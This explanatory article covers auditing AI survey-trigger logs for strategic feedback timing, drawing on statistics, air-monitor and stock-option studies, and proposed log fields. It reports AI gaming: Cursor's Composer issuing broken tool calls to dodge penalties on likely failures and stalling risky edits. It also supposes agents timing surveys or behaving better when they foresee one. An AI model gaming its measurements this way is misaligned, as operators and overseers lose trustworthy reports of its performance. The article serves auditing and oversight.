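# Auditing survey-trigger logs for evidence of strategic feedback timing

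## What is a survey-trigger log, and what counts as strategic timing?

Many AI products ask users for feedback, such as a star rating at the end of a chat, a thumbs up or down, or an answer to a one-line question about how the session is going. The operator averages the answers into a customer satisfaction (CSAT) score and treats it as a measure of how well the product works. Few operators ask after every session, because people tire of surveys, and in some products the AI system decides when to ask. If it asks mostly when a good rating is likely, the score rises even though users are no better off.

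A survey-trigger log, or trigger log, is the record of those choices. It covers each moment at which a survey could have appeared, whether one did, and what the user did with it. An auditor can't detect selective asking from the ratings alone, since they come only from sessions in which the system asked. The log also covers the sessions in which it did not ask, so an auditor can compare the two. Nobody seems to have published an audit of this kind on an AI product, so most of the methods come from statistics and other fields.

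### One survey from start to finish

Kapa sells a question-answering assistant that companies put on their websites. Its help page, *User satisfaction*, gives unusually exact rules for when the assistant asks for a rating. Each question a user types is a *decision opportunity*, a moment when the product could show a survey. An eligibility check then excludes anyone who has received a survey in the past 30 days. For everyone else, the product randomly decides to ask with a probability of 4%. The decision to ask is the *trigger*. The survey then appears, with a scale from 1 to 5 and room for a comment, and the user may or may not answer it.

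A survey can be triggered without being displayed, although the two look like one event to the user. Intercom's *Submit a CSAT rating* documents how outside software connects to Fin, Intercom's customer-service agent. When Fin requests a rating, it sends an event called "csat_requested" with the rating options attached, and the client's own software must display those options and return the user's choice. If that software drops the event, the survey has been triggered but the user never sees it.

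A survey can also end in ways other than a submitted answer or no answer. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the user can pick "Dismiss", which the product records as a response, according to Anthropic's *Data usage*. A separate, optional request to look at the session transcript may follow. Ada's *CSAT survey configuration*, from another seller of customer-service agents, describes users who tap a score but never press Submit. Depending on the channel and the settings, Ada saves the score, saves it as a partial response, or loses it. Its satisfaction reports don't count partial responses as completed ones.

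Users also differ in how willing they are to answer surveys. *USM* (2024), a paper on satisfaction surveys in a video recommendation system, found this difference and corrected for it by weighting each survey by the inverse of the estimated probability that the user answers once it is shown. An auditor studying the system's choices has to separate this effect from the trigger, because the user decides whether to answer.

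### Four kinds of trigger policy

A *trigger policy* is whatever determines whether to show a survey in a given situation. The *propensity* is the probability that the policy shows a survey in that situation. The easiest way to tell policies apart is to ask who could state the propensity in advance.

Kapa and Claude Code both decide at random whether to show a survey. Kapa's rate is known to be 4% for an eligible user, whatever the question was and however the answer turned out. Claude Code's rate is harder to determine. Anthropic's *Settings reference* lists a setting called feedbackSurveyRate, the probability that the survey appears in an eligible session. A user or an organisation can set it anywhere between 0 and 1, and if nobody does, Claude Code uses a rate that Anthropic sets remotely. Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud's Agent Platform and Microsoft Foundry don't receive remote configuration,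 so the default there is a built-in rate of 0.005, or one eligible session in 200. An auditor can find the default rate for these three platforms in the documentation, but elsewhere would need the history of the remote rate from Anthropic.

A random draw can also produce a biased sample if the pool of eligible sessions is biased. The entry for feedbackSurveyRate doesn't define "eligible". Nothing suggests that Anthropic's eligibility check depends on how the session is going, but if a product's check favored sessions that were going well, its score would be inflated even if the draw were fair.

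Under a **fixed rule**, the survey appears whenever a stated condition holds, so the propensity is 1 or 0. Ada's survey appears when a user who has sent at least one message closes the chat, or when a human agent leaves the conversation. Operators can add rules that suppress the survey. Ada suggests one for handoffs that never reached a human agent, where the rating would presumably have been poor.

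Sher explains in *Analyze and report on Fin AI Agent CSAT* that an operator can set Fin to send the survey when the customer gives positive feedback, when the customer goes inactive, or both. The operator can also add a survey to the handover to a human after negative feedback, so unhappy customers can be reached too. If the customer asks a follow-up question and gives positive feedback again, Fin resends the same survey so that they can revise their rating. An operator who selects only the positive-feedback trigger will get a flattering score, and anyone can read the rule that produces it.

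**A trained model** can decide when to ask for feedback by estimating something about the moment, and the effect on the results depends on what it estimates. *Learning from Dialogue after Deployment* (2019) trained a chatbot to predict how satisfied its partner was and used the prediction to decide when to request feedback. The chatbot's uncertainty about what to say next, the obvious alternative trigger, was a poor guide to its mistakes. The aim was to learn from failures, so the chatbot requested feedback when predicted satisfaction was low, and an average over those sessions would make it look worse than it was. Requesting feedback when predicted satisfaction was high would make it look better than it was.

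There can be a legitimate reason to let a model choose when to send a message. *Detecting Receptivity for mHealth Interventions in the Natural Environment* (2020) studied the health app *Ally*, comparing short intervention messages sent at moments chosen by a model with messages sent at random times. In most of the analyses, people were more receptive at the moments chosen by a model trained beforehand. Receptivity to the randomly timed messages also declined over the study, while receptivity with that model held steady. A survey team would also want to reach people when they are receptive, but someone in the mood to respond may also be in a good mood. Auersperg (2025), in *The Right Moment to Ask for Love*, uses this connection to promote ContextSDK, timing software for mobile apps that holds back a review request until the user is calm and skips it when the signals suggest frustration.

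**The agent can choose the timing.** LiveChatAI's *CSAT Survey AI Action* describes a chatbot product that lets the AI decide when to show the survey. The operator writes a condition in ordinary language, and the language model judges whether it holds. Suggested conditions include the user saying thank you or indicating that they are satisfied. Nobody can specify the propensity beforehand, perhaps not even roughly. Claude Code's SendFeedback tool similarly lets Claude choose when to queue draft feedback for the user to review, though these drafts are reports without scores. By default, the user sees up to three cards about such drafts per session.

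Product descriptions don't reliably show which kind of policy a product uses. Intercom writes that Fin "decides when to ask for a rating", but then explains that Fin follows a fixed rule based on the settings in the operator's workflow.

### Strategic timing

The *declared rule* is the trigger policy the operator says is in force. *Strategic timing* occurs when survey requests depend on the expected rating in ways the declared rule does not account for.

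To make this exact, let D stand for everything the declared rule takes into account (a 30-day gap, a closed chat window) and S for *predicted satisfaction*, an estimate, made before any rating, of how the user would rate the session. If the declared rule is really the one in force, then S makes no further difference once D is known:

P(survey | D, S) = P(survey | D)

Timing is strategic when this equality fails. The condition on D matters because even rules that ignore satisfaction can produce a link between being surveyed and being satisfied. Under Kapa's 30-day gap, someone who asks a single question has a 4% chance of a survey. Someone who asks 50 questions within a month gets at most one survey, with a probability of about 87% (one minus 0.96 to the power of 50), or 1.7% per question. If heavy users are less satisfied, Kapa's *trigger rate*, the share of decision opportunities at which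 a survey appears, will be higher for satisfied users. The declared rule fully explains this difference, since the probability is still 4% for every eligible user.

The definition also excludes some misleading practices. An operator who declares "we ask after positive feedback" and does so is not timing strategically, but the score will be just as misleading to anyone who takes it for the satisfaction of all users. Readers who know the rule can at least discount the score. A vague rule such as "the AI asks when it seems appropriate" is worse, because almost any pattern is compatible with it. An auditor can therefore apply the definition only when the operator has committed to a specific rule.

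This definition covers behaviour regardless of intent. A bug would meet it, as would a threshold that an engineer tuned on last quarter's scores, or an agent that had worked out that its ratings matter and planned accordingly. People disagree about whether "strategic" should be reserved for cases like the agent's, but the test above can be run without settling that. A system that broke its declared rule to survey unhappy users would also meet the definition, although the practical worry is timing that favours happy ones.

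### Ten thousand sessions

Suppose a product handles 10,000 sessions, each with one decision opportunity, and 70% of the sessions satisfy the user. The system shows a rating survey in 6% of the satisfying sessions and 2% of the others. Assume for now that everyone who sees the survey answers it honestly.

| | Sessions | Trigger rate | Ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| User satisfied | 7,000 | 6% | 420 good |
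| User not satisfied | 3,000 | 2% | 60 bad |
| All | 10,000 | 4.8% | 480 |

The score is 420 out of 480, or 87.5%. The truth is 70%.

To get this result, the system only has to predict who is satisfied somewhat better than chance. It still surveys some unhappy users, so the operator receives real complaints. Someone who checks the overall trigger rate against a declared 4.8% will find it correct, because a flat random draw at that rate would also have produced about 480 ratings. The random draw would have included about 336 good ratings and 144 bad ones.

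There are 7 satisfied sessions for every 3 unsatisfied ones, and the system is three times as likely to ask for a rating in the satisfied ones. The ratio of satisfied to unsatisfied ratings is therefore 21 to 3, or 7 to 1, which means 87.5% of ratings come from satisfied sessions. Any two trigger rates with the same 3 to 1 ratio would give the same percentage.

If some users don't answer, the score changes and can hide part of the problem. If 40% of the satisfied users and 60% of the unsatisfied ones answer, 168 good and 36 bad ratings come in, for a score of 82.4%. The unsatisfied users' higher response rate partly offsets the effect of the system surveying them less often, even though the system's behaviour hasn't changed.

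### How a small correlation makes a large error

*Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)* (Meng, 2018) gives an identity that splits this kind of error into three factors. For each session, let G be 1 if the user was satisfied and 0 if not, and let R be 1 if the session was rated and 0 if not. The average rating among rated sessions is the average of R × G over all sessions, divided by the average of R. The error is this value minus the true average of G, which equals the covariance of R and G divided by the average of R.

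The average of R is simply f, the share of sessions with a rating. A covariance is a correlation times two standard deviations, and a variable that is 1 with frequency f and otherwise 0 has a standard deviation of √(f(1 − f)). Putting that in gives

error of the mean = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ

where ρ is the correlation between having a rating and being satisfied, and σ is the standard deviation of satisfaction across all sessions. Meng calls the three factors data quality, data quantity and problem difficulty. No assumption about randomness goes into the derivation. It is algebra, and it holds for any set of recorded values as long as the values themselves are right.

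In the example, f is 0.048, so the middle factor is √(0.952/0.048), or about 4.45. With 70% satisfied, σ is √(0.7 × 0.3), or about 0.458. The error is 0.175, so ρ is about 0.086.

A correlation of only 0.086, too small to see on a scatter plot, moves the score by 17.5 points because so few sessions carry a rating that the quantity factor multiplies it by more than four. The operator's 480 ratings are about as informative as seven ratings from a proper random draw, which would have a typical error of the same size (0.21, the variance of satisfaction, divided by the square of 0.175, is about seven).

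In survey data on the 2016 US presidential election, Meng found a correlation of only about −0.005 between reporting a vote for Donald Trump and being in the data. For a sample of 1% of eligible voters, about 2.3 million people, that correlation is enough to make the simple average no more accurate than the average from a random sample of about 400.

### Why more ratings do not help

Collecting more ratings under the same policy makes the operator more confident in the score without making it more accurate. Meng calls this the Big Data Paradox ("the more the data, the surer we fool ourselves"). If the operator waits until the product has handled 100,000 sessions, the policy yields 4,200 good ratings and 600 bad ones, for a score of 87.5%. The usual 95% margin of error shrinks from about 3 points to about 1, but the score is as wrong as before.

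Asking more often can't move the score towards the truth unless the ratio between the two trigger rates changes. If the policy asked in every satisfying session and a third of the others, it would collect 7,000 good ratings and 1,000 bad ones, covering 80% of all sessions, but the score would still be 87.5%. In the identity, the quantity factor falls from 4.45 to 0.5, but ρ rises from 0.086 to 0.76, so their product is unchanged.

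A random draw avoids this because it keeps ρ small. Meng shows that under random sampling ρ is typically about one over the square root of the number of cases, so it shrinks as sessions increase. With 10,000 sessions that is 0.01, and the system's 0.086 is about 8.6 times what chance would produce. The same selective policy compares worse with chance in a product with more sessions. With a million sessions, chance would produce 0.001, and the policy's ρ, still 0.086, would be 86 times that.

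One criticism of the identity applies directly here. Reinhart and Tibshirani (2021), in *Big data, big problems*, objected that the identity concerns only the estimation of an average, and that a biased survey can still track a trend if the bias stays constant. They ran the American arm of an online Covid survey that also covered vaccination in India. Yang, Dempsey and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the big data paradox for various estimands using vaccination data*, applied the identity to the Indian data, which had about 25,000 answers in a typical week. They found those answers only as informative as a random sample of 2, but as informative as a random sample of roughly 1,900 for estimating the change from one week to the next. Reinhart and Tibshirani also pointed out that the identity does not account for people who answer inaccurately.

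The point about trends partly holds for satisfaction scores if trigger rates stay constant. If true satisfaction in the example falls from 70% to 60%, the score falls from 87.5% to 81.8%, so the operator sees the right direction but only a little more than half of the drop. Trigger rates can change, however, when a model is retrained or an agent is updated. If the rate in unsatisfying sessions falls from 2% to 1%, the score rises from 87.5% to 93.3% even though the service hasn't changed.

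An operator who has only the 480 ratings can't calculate ρ, because it depends on the 9,520 unrated sessions. The vaccination researchers could calculate it because governments had published official counts to compare with the survey, but there is no official count of satisfied users.

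## Has anyone been caught choosing when to be measured?

Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, has reported two ways its coding model learned to avoid bad grades during training, but neither involved a survey. The closest precedent for a survey audit comes from air pollution monitoring in the United States, where researchers tested whether local monitors stopped recording when the agencies that ran them expected bad air.

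### How Composer avoided bad grades

*Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor uses the reactions of real users to train Composer, its model for writing and editing code at a user's request. In reinforcement learning (RL), a system earns numerical rewards, and training makes the rewarded behaviour more common. Cursor releases a version of Composer to users, turns their reactions into rewards, uses those to adjust the model, and releases the new version if it passes a set of tests. Each cycle takes about five hours.

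Composer works partly through tool calls, which are instructions to read a file or run a command. Cursor originally discarded training examples that contained invalid calls. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because discarded examples received no negative reward. Cursor fixed this by keeping those examples and counting the invalid calls against the model.

Some invented scores show why the broken calls raised Composer's reward. Suppose a success earns +1, a failure earns −1, and a broken call earns 0 because the example is discarded. If Composer succeeds with probability p, an honest attempt scores 2p − 1 on average. That is below 0 when p is below one half, so a broken call scores better on those tasks. Once a broken call also earns −1, it can't score better than an honest attempt. A system that decides when to show a survey can raise its expected score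 in a similar way, but the threshold is the current average rather than 0, so it gains by leaving out any session with an expected rating below that average.

In the other case, part of Composer's reward came from the edits it made, and code it didn't write couldn't count against it. It learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions. Cursor wants Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous, but a quirk in the reward function meant that the incentive to ask never reversed. Cursor noticed the falling editing rate through monitoring and changed the reward function to stabilise it.

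Jackson and colleagues don't explain how they noticed the broken calls, and they give no figures for how often Composer issued them or how accurately it picked out the tasks it would have failed. They describe the calls as deliberate, but ordinary training could produce them without any plan, since behaviour that escapes a penalty tends to become more common. They argue that such tricks are less likely to succeed when a model is trained on real users, because users trying to get work done are less forgiving than a benchmark. Unforgiving users offer less protection when the trick removes the bad outcome from the data, as the broken calls did.

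Selective survey timing may not be as easy to see on a chart as a falling editing rate, because the overall trigger rate can look normal, as in the earlier example of 10,000 sessions. To catch it, an auditor has to compare the decision to measure with the result the system predicted. The pollution researchers found a way to do this.

### Why an agency might skip a bad day

Under the US Clean Air Act, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sets limits for outdoor air pollutants, while state and local agencies run the monitors that show whether each county meets them. A county that fails is classed as "nonattainment", which brings costly obligations. For example, a company planning a new factory there must install the technology with the lowest achievable emissions, regardless of cost.

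An air quality monitor can typically miss up to 25% of its scheduled readings in a quarter. The EPA ignores the missing days, in effect assuming that the air was the same as on the recorded days. In many states, the agency that runs the monitors also forecasts air quality, so it has a good idea of which days will be bad.

Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021), in *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, begin with a suspicious gap in air monitoring. In September 2013, two of the three lanes to the George Washington Bridge in Fort Lee, New Jersey, closed for five days in what turned out to be political retribution. An air monitor on a firehouse roof in nearby Jersey City recorded nothing from 6 to 18 September, its longest gap in the decade since it was installed. The EPA blamed an equipment malfunction, and the gap began three days before the lanes closed. Mu, Rubin and Zou ask whether this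 monitor, and others like it, regularly missed days when the agency expected bad air, but they don't try to settle what happened that week.

A small model in the study shows what an agency would do if it cared only about penalties and costs. Suppose that n_v days in a period violate the standard and n_c days comply, for a total of N. The agency chooses how many violating days (r_v) and compliant days (r_c) to report so as to minimise

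p_v(r_v) + p_m(N − r_v − r_c) + c × (r_v + r_c)

where p_v is the penalty for reported violations, p_m is the penalty for missing days, and c is the cost of one reading. Both penalties rise, and each additional violation or missing day costs more than the one before.

Suppose the agency reports a violating day and leaves out a compliant one. Swapping the two leaves the number of readings unchanged and lowers the penalty for violations, so the agency should always swap. It therefore reports no violating days until it has used up all the compliant ones. It reports everything only if

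p_m′(0) ≥ c + p_v′(n_v)

The left side is the penalty for the first day left out, and the right side is what the agency saves by leaving out a day with a violation. When a regulator tolerates gaps on up to a quarter of the days, the penalty is close to zero.

The model assumes that the agency knows in advance how every day will turn out, which no forecaster does. Still, a survey quota would share the weakness shown in the model. If an operator only requires a minimum number of ratings, the system can fill the quota from sessions that it predicts will go well.

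### Pollution alerts as a record of expectations

To identify the days when the agency expected bad air, the researchers used local air quality alerts, which ask people to spend less time outdoors and drive less. State and local agencies issue these alerts when their own forecasts predict unhealthy air, often a day ahead. The researchers couldn't use the monitor's readings because those are missing on the days in question.

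An alert is therefore a dated, public record of what local government expected before the measurement. In a survey audit, predicted satisfaction has the same role. Alerts have the advantage of being the government's own forecasts, whereas an auditor may have to estimate what an AI system predicted.

Jersey City had 37 alert days in the study period. When alerts ran for several days in a row, the researchers kept only the first, which left 21 alert events between 2007 and 2014. Around each event they took 30 days before and 30 days after, and checked on which days the firehouse monitor had produced data. They called the share of scheduled days with data the capture rate. Their test statistic was

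T = (average capture rate from 3 days before to 3 days after the alert) − (average capture rate from 11 to 30 days before and after it)

Neither average includes the days in between. If the agency's expectations don't affect when the monitor runs, T should be close to 0.

For the firehouse monitor, T was −0.101. The capture rate was normally 88% but was about 10 points lower in the week around an alert. The largest drop, 28.6 points, came on the alert day and the day before.

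Over 21 alerts, a drop of 28.6 points means only about six more missing readings than usual on the alert day itself. Standard significance tests rely on approximations that may fail with so few events, so the researchers used placebo dates. They picked 21 random dates, none within a month of a real alert, calculated T as though alerts had occurred then, and repeated this 5,000 times. In either direction, 1.4% of the placebo results were as extreme as the real one, which gives a p-value of 0.014.

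The capture rate began to fall several days before the alert. If issuing an alert interrupted the monitor, the drop should appear only on the alert day. Mu and colleagues think the agency saw the pollution coming and changed its monitoring effort in advance.

Placebo dates can't rule out everything that tends to accompany an alert. Hot, still weather, for example, might cause both bad air and equipment failures. The researchers therefore trained three kinds of statistical model to predict missing readings from temperature, wind, rain and other weather data from the same and previous days. None did better than predicting that every reading would be present. That baseline is hard to beat when few readings are missing, because it is usually right, but the result was the same when the researchers gave the missing days extra weight.

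They also considered whether missing readings could affect the alerts, since the forecasts use monitor data. If a monitor tended to fail on high-pollution days for innocent reasons, the forecasters would see less pollution and issue fewer alerts, which would work against the pattern the study found.

### Testing 1,359 monitors

Mu and colleagues then ran the same test on 1,359 monitors in 167 counties, covering six pollutants from 2004 to 2015. They included only monitors that were supposed to run every day, at least in season, so any missing day was a departure from the schedule.

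Even if every agency were honest, about 5% of the monitors, or 68, would have a p-value below 0.05 by chance. The actual share was 11.7%, or 159 monitors. The test counts both unusual drops and unusual increases in the capture rate around alerts. The excess came from monitors with drops, as you would expect if agencies were hiding pollution, since they would have no reason to record more on bad days.

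The researchers also applied the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged cases. It sorts the N p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest k for which

p_(k) ≤ 0.05 × k / N

where p_(k) is the kth smallest. It then flags the monitors with the k smallest values. After the researchers controlled for false discoveries, 5.2% of the monitors remained, or about 70. With a limit of 5%, one would expect only three or four of those to be false alarms.

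The Jersey City monitor can't be among them. For a p-value of 0.014 to pass, at least 381 of the 1,359 monitors would need p-values that low, and only 159 were below 0.05. The 0.014 is still fair evidence about that monitor alone, because the researchers had a reason to suspect it before they tested it. It would be much weaker evidence if they had found it while searching through more than a thousand monitors. For the same reason, a low p-value is stronger evidence for an auditor who tests one suspected survey system than for one who scans a thousand customer accounts for odd patterns.

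The 159 monitors on the longer list are also clustered geographically, with 90 of them in fourteen metropolitan areas. The statistical test did not use location, so the researchers take the clustering as a sign of state or local government influence.

| Metropolitan area | Tested | Flagged (p ≤ 0.05) | Expected by chance | One of the 14? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 86 | 23 | 4.3 | Yes |
| Houston | 49 | 12 | 2.5 | Yes |
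| Hanford–Corcoran, California | 9 | 5 | 0.5 | Yes |
| New York–Newark–Jersey City | 33 | 5 | 1.7 | Yes |
| Los Angeles | 72 | 4 | 3.6 | Yes |
| Philadelphia | 51 | 2 | 2.6 | No |
| Chicago | 29 | 1 | 1.5 | No |

The 14 areas have the most flagged monitors, but not necessarily a suspicious share of them. Los Angeles, for example, has about as many as chance would produce. The counts in Phoenix and Houston are much harder to attribute to chance. Even there, the flags aren't independent evidence, because monitors in the same area share weather, alert dates and often an agency. A maintenance routine that the agency used at all its sites could flag many of them at once.

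The pattern is also consistent with incentives. Monitors in counties that had been in nonattainment were 6.6 percentage points more likely to be on the longer list, a large difference given that 11.7% of all monitors were on it. Monitors with drops in the capture rate accounted for this link, which also held when the researchers compared counties within the same state.

### What the missing days probably looked like

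A monitor that skips alert days may still give a fair average if the skipped days were no more polluted than the rest. To check, Mu and colleagues estimated the missing readings for fine particles (PM2.5) in two ways. The first method averaged the readings of other monitors within 20 miles, giving closer ones more weight. On days when the monitor did run, this method's estimates explained 81.4% of the variation in the real readings. But it could fill in only 38.6% of the missing days, because many monitors had no other working monitor in range. The second method used a published model that combines satellite measurements, weather and land use, and it covered all the missing days.

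Both methods gave nearly the same results. For the flagged monitors, very polluted days were more common among the missing days than among the recorded ones. The estimated level was above 15 micrograms per cubic metre, the annual standard at the time, on about 23% of the missing days, and above the daily standard of 35 on 2.7%. For all other monitors, pollution looked similar on missing and recorded days.

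This is stronger evidence than the alert test alone because it doesn't depend on alerts. The researchers picked out the monitors by what happened around a few dozen dates, and the same monitors also missed polluted days in general. They recorded less data in their more polluted years, which the other monitors didn't. The evidence shows that the recorded average made the air look cleaner than it was, but not who switched a monitor off or why.

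### The maintenance explanation

Mu and colleagues showed their findings to a senior scientist and a statistician in the EPA's air monitoring group. The officials suggested that agencies might take monitors offline for maintenance to prepare for an approaching pollution episode. They didn't think the patterns necessarily showed wrongdoing, but they agreed that it was worth telling an agency that its data looked different from everyone else's.

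The researchers replied that this doesn't fit the data, because the monitors missed the pollution peaks. That is a good objection to the maintenance as a policy, since preparing for an episode makes little sense if the monitor is offline when it arrives. It is a weaker objection to the claim about motive, because a well-meaning crew could start too late or take longer than planned. The bias in the data is the same whether or not the crew meant to miss the peaks.

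Mu and colleagues published the final version of their study in the *Review of Economics and Statistics* in May 2026. The EPA Office of Inspector General had also looked into missing data. Its *Evaluation of the EPA's Oversight of State and Local Ambient Air Monitoring* (2025) describes a preliminary screening that the EPA's air quality office presented in 2022. The office found no sign that the network as a whole missed more data when pollution was high. But at 79 of 1,343 PM2.5 sites, a larger share of data was missing on high-pollution days than on other days. A screen of that size will flag some sites by chance.

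The Inspector General's staff ran their own screening with pollution estimates for 2016 to 2020, based largely on satellite data. Of 609 sites that were supposed to run daily, 22 (3.6%) had significantly worse air on days they were offline. Some sites had the opposite pattern. The evaluation found no malicious behaviour at any specific site.

It also explains why a written reason for a gap may not show whether someone timed the gap to avoid a high reading. When a scheduled reading is missing, the agency should submit a code for the reason. It can choose from 143 codes, which also cover other kinds of notes, and the EPA leaves their interpretation to the agency. An agency that expects a day of high pollution could schedule maintenance for that day and truthfully record "maintenance". The Inspector General's staff found no improper use of the codes, but also found that the EPA checks very few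 of them. In a 2024 audit of the San Francisco Bay Area's agency, EPA staff selected about 20 data points for detailed review. The Inspector General estimated that the agency would have submitted about 446,000 for PM2.5 alone over the three years the audit covered, including nearly 3,000 codes for missing readings.

The evaluation recommended regularly screening all sites against independent pollution estimates and following up locally where a site looks unusual, and the EPA agreed. Screening would help the EPA decide which records to examine by hand, since reading 20 of 446,000 entries will almost never reveal a pattern in their timing.

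### When the schedule is fixed

Measurements can still be biased when the agency can't choose the days. Some monitors run only once every six days, on a schedule that the EPA publishes in advance. Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used satellite data to compare the air around these monitors on scheduled and unscheduled days. The air was significantly worse on unscheduled days. Pollution itself fell on the monitored days, especially when a city was at high risk of violating the standard. Selective monitor shutdowns can't explain the difference, because the calendar was fixed. Cities also issued more air quality warnings on monitored days, which suggests that local governments helped coordinate the reductions.

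The average difference was only 1.6%, according to the EPA Office of Inspector General's summary of the study. It rose above 7% when a county's recent pollution was close to the limit and was almost zero when its recent air had been good. After an agency permanently shut down a monitor, the air nearby was no longer worse on the days when that monitor would have been off, so an unrelated six-day cycle is unlikely to explain the difference.

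An AI product could produce the same kind of error even if it chose sessions to survey at random. If an agent could tell near the start of a session that a survey would follow, it could take more care in that session. The trigger log would look normal, but the ratings would reflect service that most users never received. Auditors could detect this by comparing the ratings with those from surveys the agent can't foresee, but not by testing the timing alone.

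Access to real-time data is a risk, as is advance knowledge of the schedule. In 2017, the Texas environmental regulator gave a company near real-time air data at five-minute intervals. The company allegedly used the data to adjust its emissions so that a nearby monitor would detect less, according to a news report that the Inspector General cites. The Inspector General's first recommendation was to restrict access to the monitoring calendar, and the EPA accepted it.

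### Backdated stock options

Executives have also chosen a measurement date after seeing the result. A stock option gives its holder the right to buy shares at a set price, usually the market price on the day of the grant, so an option granted when the share price is low is worth more. Researchers had noticed that share prices tended to fall before grants to executives and rise afterwards, even after allowing for the stock's usual movements. Companies might have granted options just before they expected the price to rise, timed good and bad news around the grants, or backdated the grants by looking back over past prices and writing down a favourable date.

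Part of the pattern came from movements in the market as a whole, which pointed towards backdating, because without it executives would have had to predict those movements. A change in the law then provided a better test. Until August 2002, many executives could report a grant as late as 45 days after the end of the company's financial year. From 29 August 2002, they had to report it to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, within two business days. This left little time to look back for a better price, but executives could still grant options before an expected rise. If such timing explained the pattern, the new deadline should have made little difference.

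Heron and Lie (2006), in *Does backdating explain the stock price pattern around executive stock option grants?*, compared share prices around grants to chief executives before and after a two-day reporting deadline took effect. From January 2000 until the deadline took effect, the unusual fall in price in the week before a grant was roughly six times as large as it was under the new rule, and the unusual rise in the week after was about five times as large. Under the new rule, the pattern vanished completely for grants reported within one day. It was still visible for grants reported in two days, and stronger for the roughly one in five reported late. Heron and Lie concluded that backdating explained most of the original pattern.

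A general change in corporate behaviour after the Enron and WorldCom scandals could explain some of the decline. It doesn't easily explain why the pattern appeared in late reports but not in prompt ones under the same rule and in the same years.

*Ending Executive Manipulations of Incentive Compensation* (2016) found that executives ignored the two-day filing deadline and continued to backdate grants. Their late filings were easy to identify because the SEC's records contain both the claimed grant date and the filing date.

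## What must the log record for an audit to be possible?

A survey auditor, like the researchers who studied stock option grants, depends on records made at the time, and a list of the surveys that users saw is not enough for an audit.

The selective product with 10,000 sessions collected 420 good ratings and 60 bad ones. A product that surveyed a random 4.8% of its sessions would collect about the same numbers if 87.5% of its users were satisfied, so no one could tell the two products apart by analyzing only their lists of surveys.

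The two products differ in the 9,520 sessions without a survey. About 69% of those users were satisfied in the selective product, compared with 87.5% in the honest one. An auditor can't observe these users' satisfaction directly, but can estimate it if the log includes details of their sessions.

Mu and colleagues knew which pollution readings were missing because each monitor had a schedule. A survey system has no such schedule, so its log has to list the moments when the system could have shown a survey but didn't.

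### What an entry contains

An auditor can use a trigger log for three tests. The first checks whether the trigger rate rises with predicted satisfaction. The second compares ratings from surveys the system triggered with ratings from *control surveys*, which are assigned by a random draw that the system neither makes nor foresees. The third is *counterfactual replay*, in which the auditor reruns the trigger policy on stored situations, unchanged or altered, to see whether it would trigger a survey.

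The table gives two invented entries from the selective product. The operator has declared that anyone who hasn't seen a survey for 30 days has a 4.8% chance of getting one.

| Field | Survey shown | Survey not shown | What the auditor uses it for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opportunity number | 20418 | 20419 | Finding missing or duplicate entries |
| Time of decision | 10:32:07 | 10:32:51 | Checking that the decision came before the rating |
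| Session and turn | A731, turn 4 | B208, turn 12 | Grouping turns into sessions |
| Situation | No errors, user wrote "thanks" | Three errors, user repeated a request | Estimating satisfaction, replay |
| Eligible | Yes, last survey 41 days ago | Yes, never surveyed | Setting aside cases that the declared rule excludes |
| Decided by | System's policy | System's policy | Separating out control surveys |
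| Propensity | 0.06 | 0.02 | Comparison with the declared 0.048 |
| Random draw | 0.0513 | 0.0334 | Recalculating the decision |
| Decision | Show | Don't show | Trigger rate |
| Policy and model versions | P12, M4 | P12, M4 | Replay, spotting changes over time |
| Displayed | Yes | No | Separating triggers from display failures |
| Response | 5 out of 5 | None | Comparison with control surveys |

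The software shows a survey when the random draw is below the propensity. With the declared propensity of 0.048, it would have made the opposite decision in both entries. These two entries are enough to show that the declared rule was not in force, but many more would be needed to show that the departures favour satisfied users.

The audit only works if the software records the probability of asking for feedback that it actually used. When a language model decides whether to ask, nobody sets a probability, so the auditor has to estimate one by replaying the decision.

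The situation field should cover everything the policy had access to, including details the declared rule doesn't use, because the auditor has to check that the policy didn't use them either. It also has to describe the situation at the time of the decision, because the rating may influence a description written after it arrives.

Survey tools already record some of these fields. Formbricks' *Lifecycle Events*, a guide to one company's survey software, explains that a call to the software often produces no survey. The software first checks the cooldown period, the targeting and a percentage setting, among other things. It can then notify the operator's app when a survey is shown, answered or closed. An operator who stores only those notifications has no record of the calls that produced no survey, or of why they didn't. An auditor needs the reason to distinguish users who were ineligible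 because of a cooldown from those who were eligible but excluded by the percentage setting's random draw.

Claude Code's permission log is a better example to follow. Claude Code often needs permission before it uses a tool, and Anthropic documents an event that records each permission decision, including whether the answer was yes or no and where the decision came from. Tool result events exist only for calls that ran, so an audit that counted only those would miss every refusal.

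A trigger log should identify causes more precisely than even the permission event does. That event's source "config" covers project settings, company policy, earlier approvals and several other causes, without indicating which one applied. It also covers permission requests that failed for technical reasons, which Claude Code used to record as rejections by the user. An auditor comparing records from before and after this relabelling could mistake it for a change in behaviour, so the log should also include the version of the logging software.

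Duplicate entries cause a similar problem. PostHog's *Manual feedback event capture*, a guide to collecting ratings of AI responses, warns that operators who don't keep their own record of who has responded may log the same survey as shown more than once, which distorts the response rate. Giving each opportunity a unique number makes duplicates easy to find.

A version number is useful only if the auditor can look up what changed. *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2022) proposed that developers keep a running document about any system that learns from feedback, with a changelog that records each update and the reason for it. The document would also explain how they measure the feedback, whether the sample could be biased and whether they discard any data. The question about discarded data would have pointed towards Composer's broken tool calls.

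### When could an agent have asked?

If a survey can appear only when a chat closes, each chat is one decision opportunity. An agent that can ask for feedback at any turn has an opportunity at each one, but most go unrecorded because the surrounding software logs calls to the survey tool but not decisions to carry on without asking. The software therefore has to write an entry at the end of every turn, whether or not the agent asked.

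The auditor must then choose whether to count turns or sessions, and the choice can create or hide a pattern. Suppose smooth sessions take 4 turns, difficult ones take 12, and each session has at most one survey.

| Trigger policy | Trigger rate | Smooth session | Difficult session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surveys 5% of sessions | Per session | 5% | 5% |
| | Per turn | 1.25% | 0.42% |
| Asks with 1% probability at each turn | Per session | 3.9% | 11.4% |
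| | Per eligible turn | 1% | 1% |

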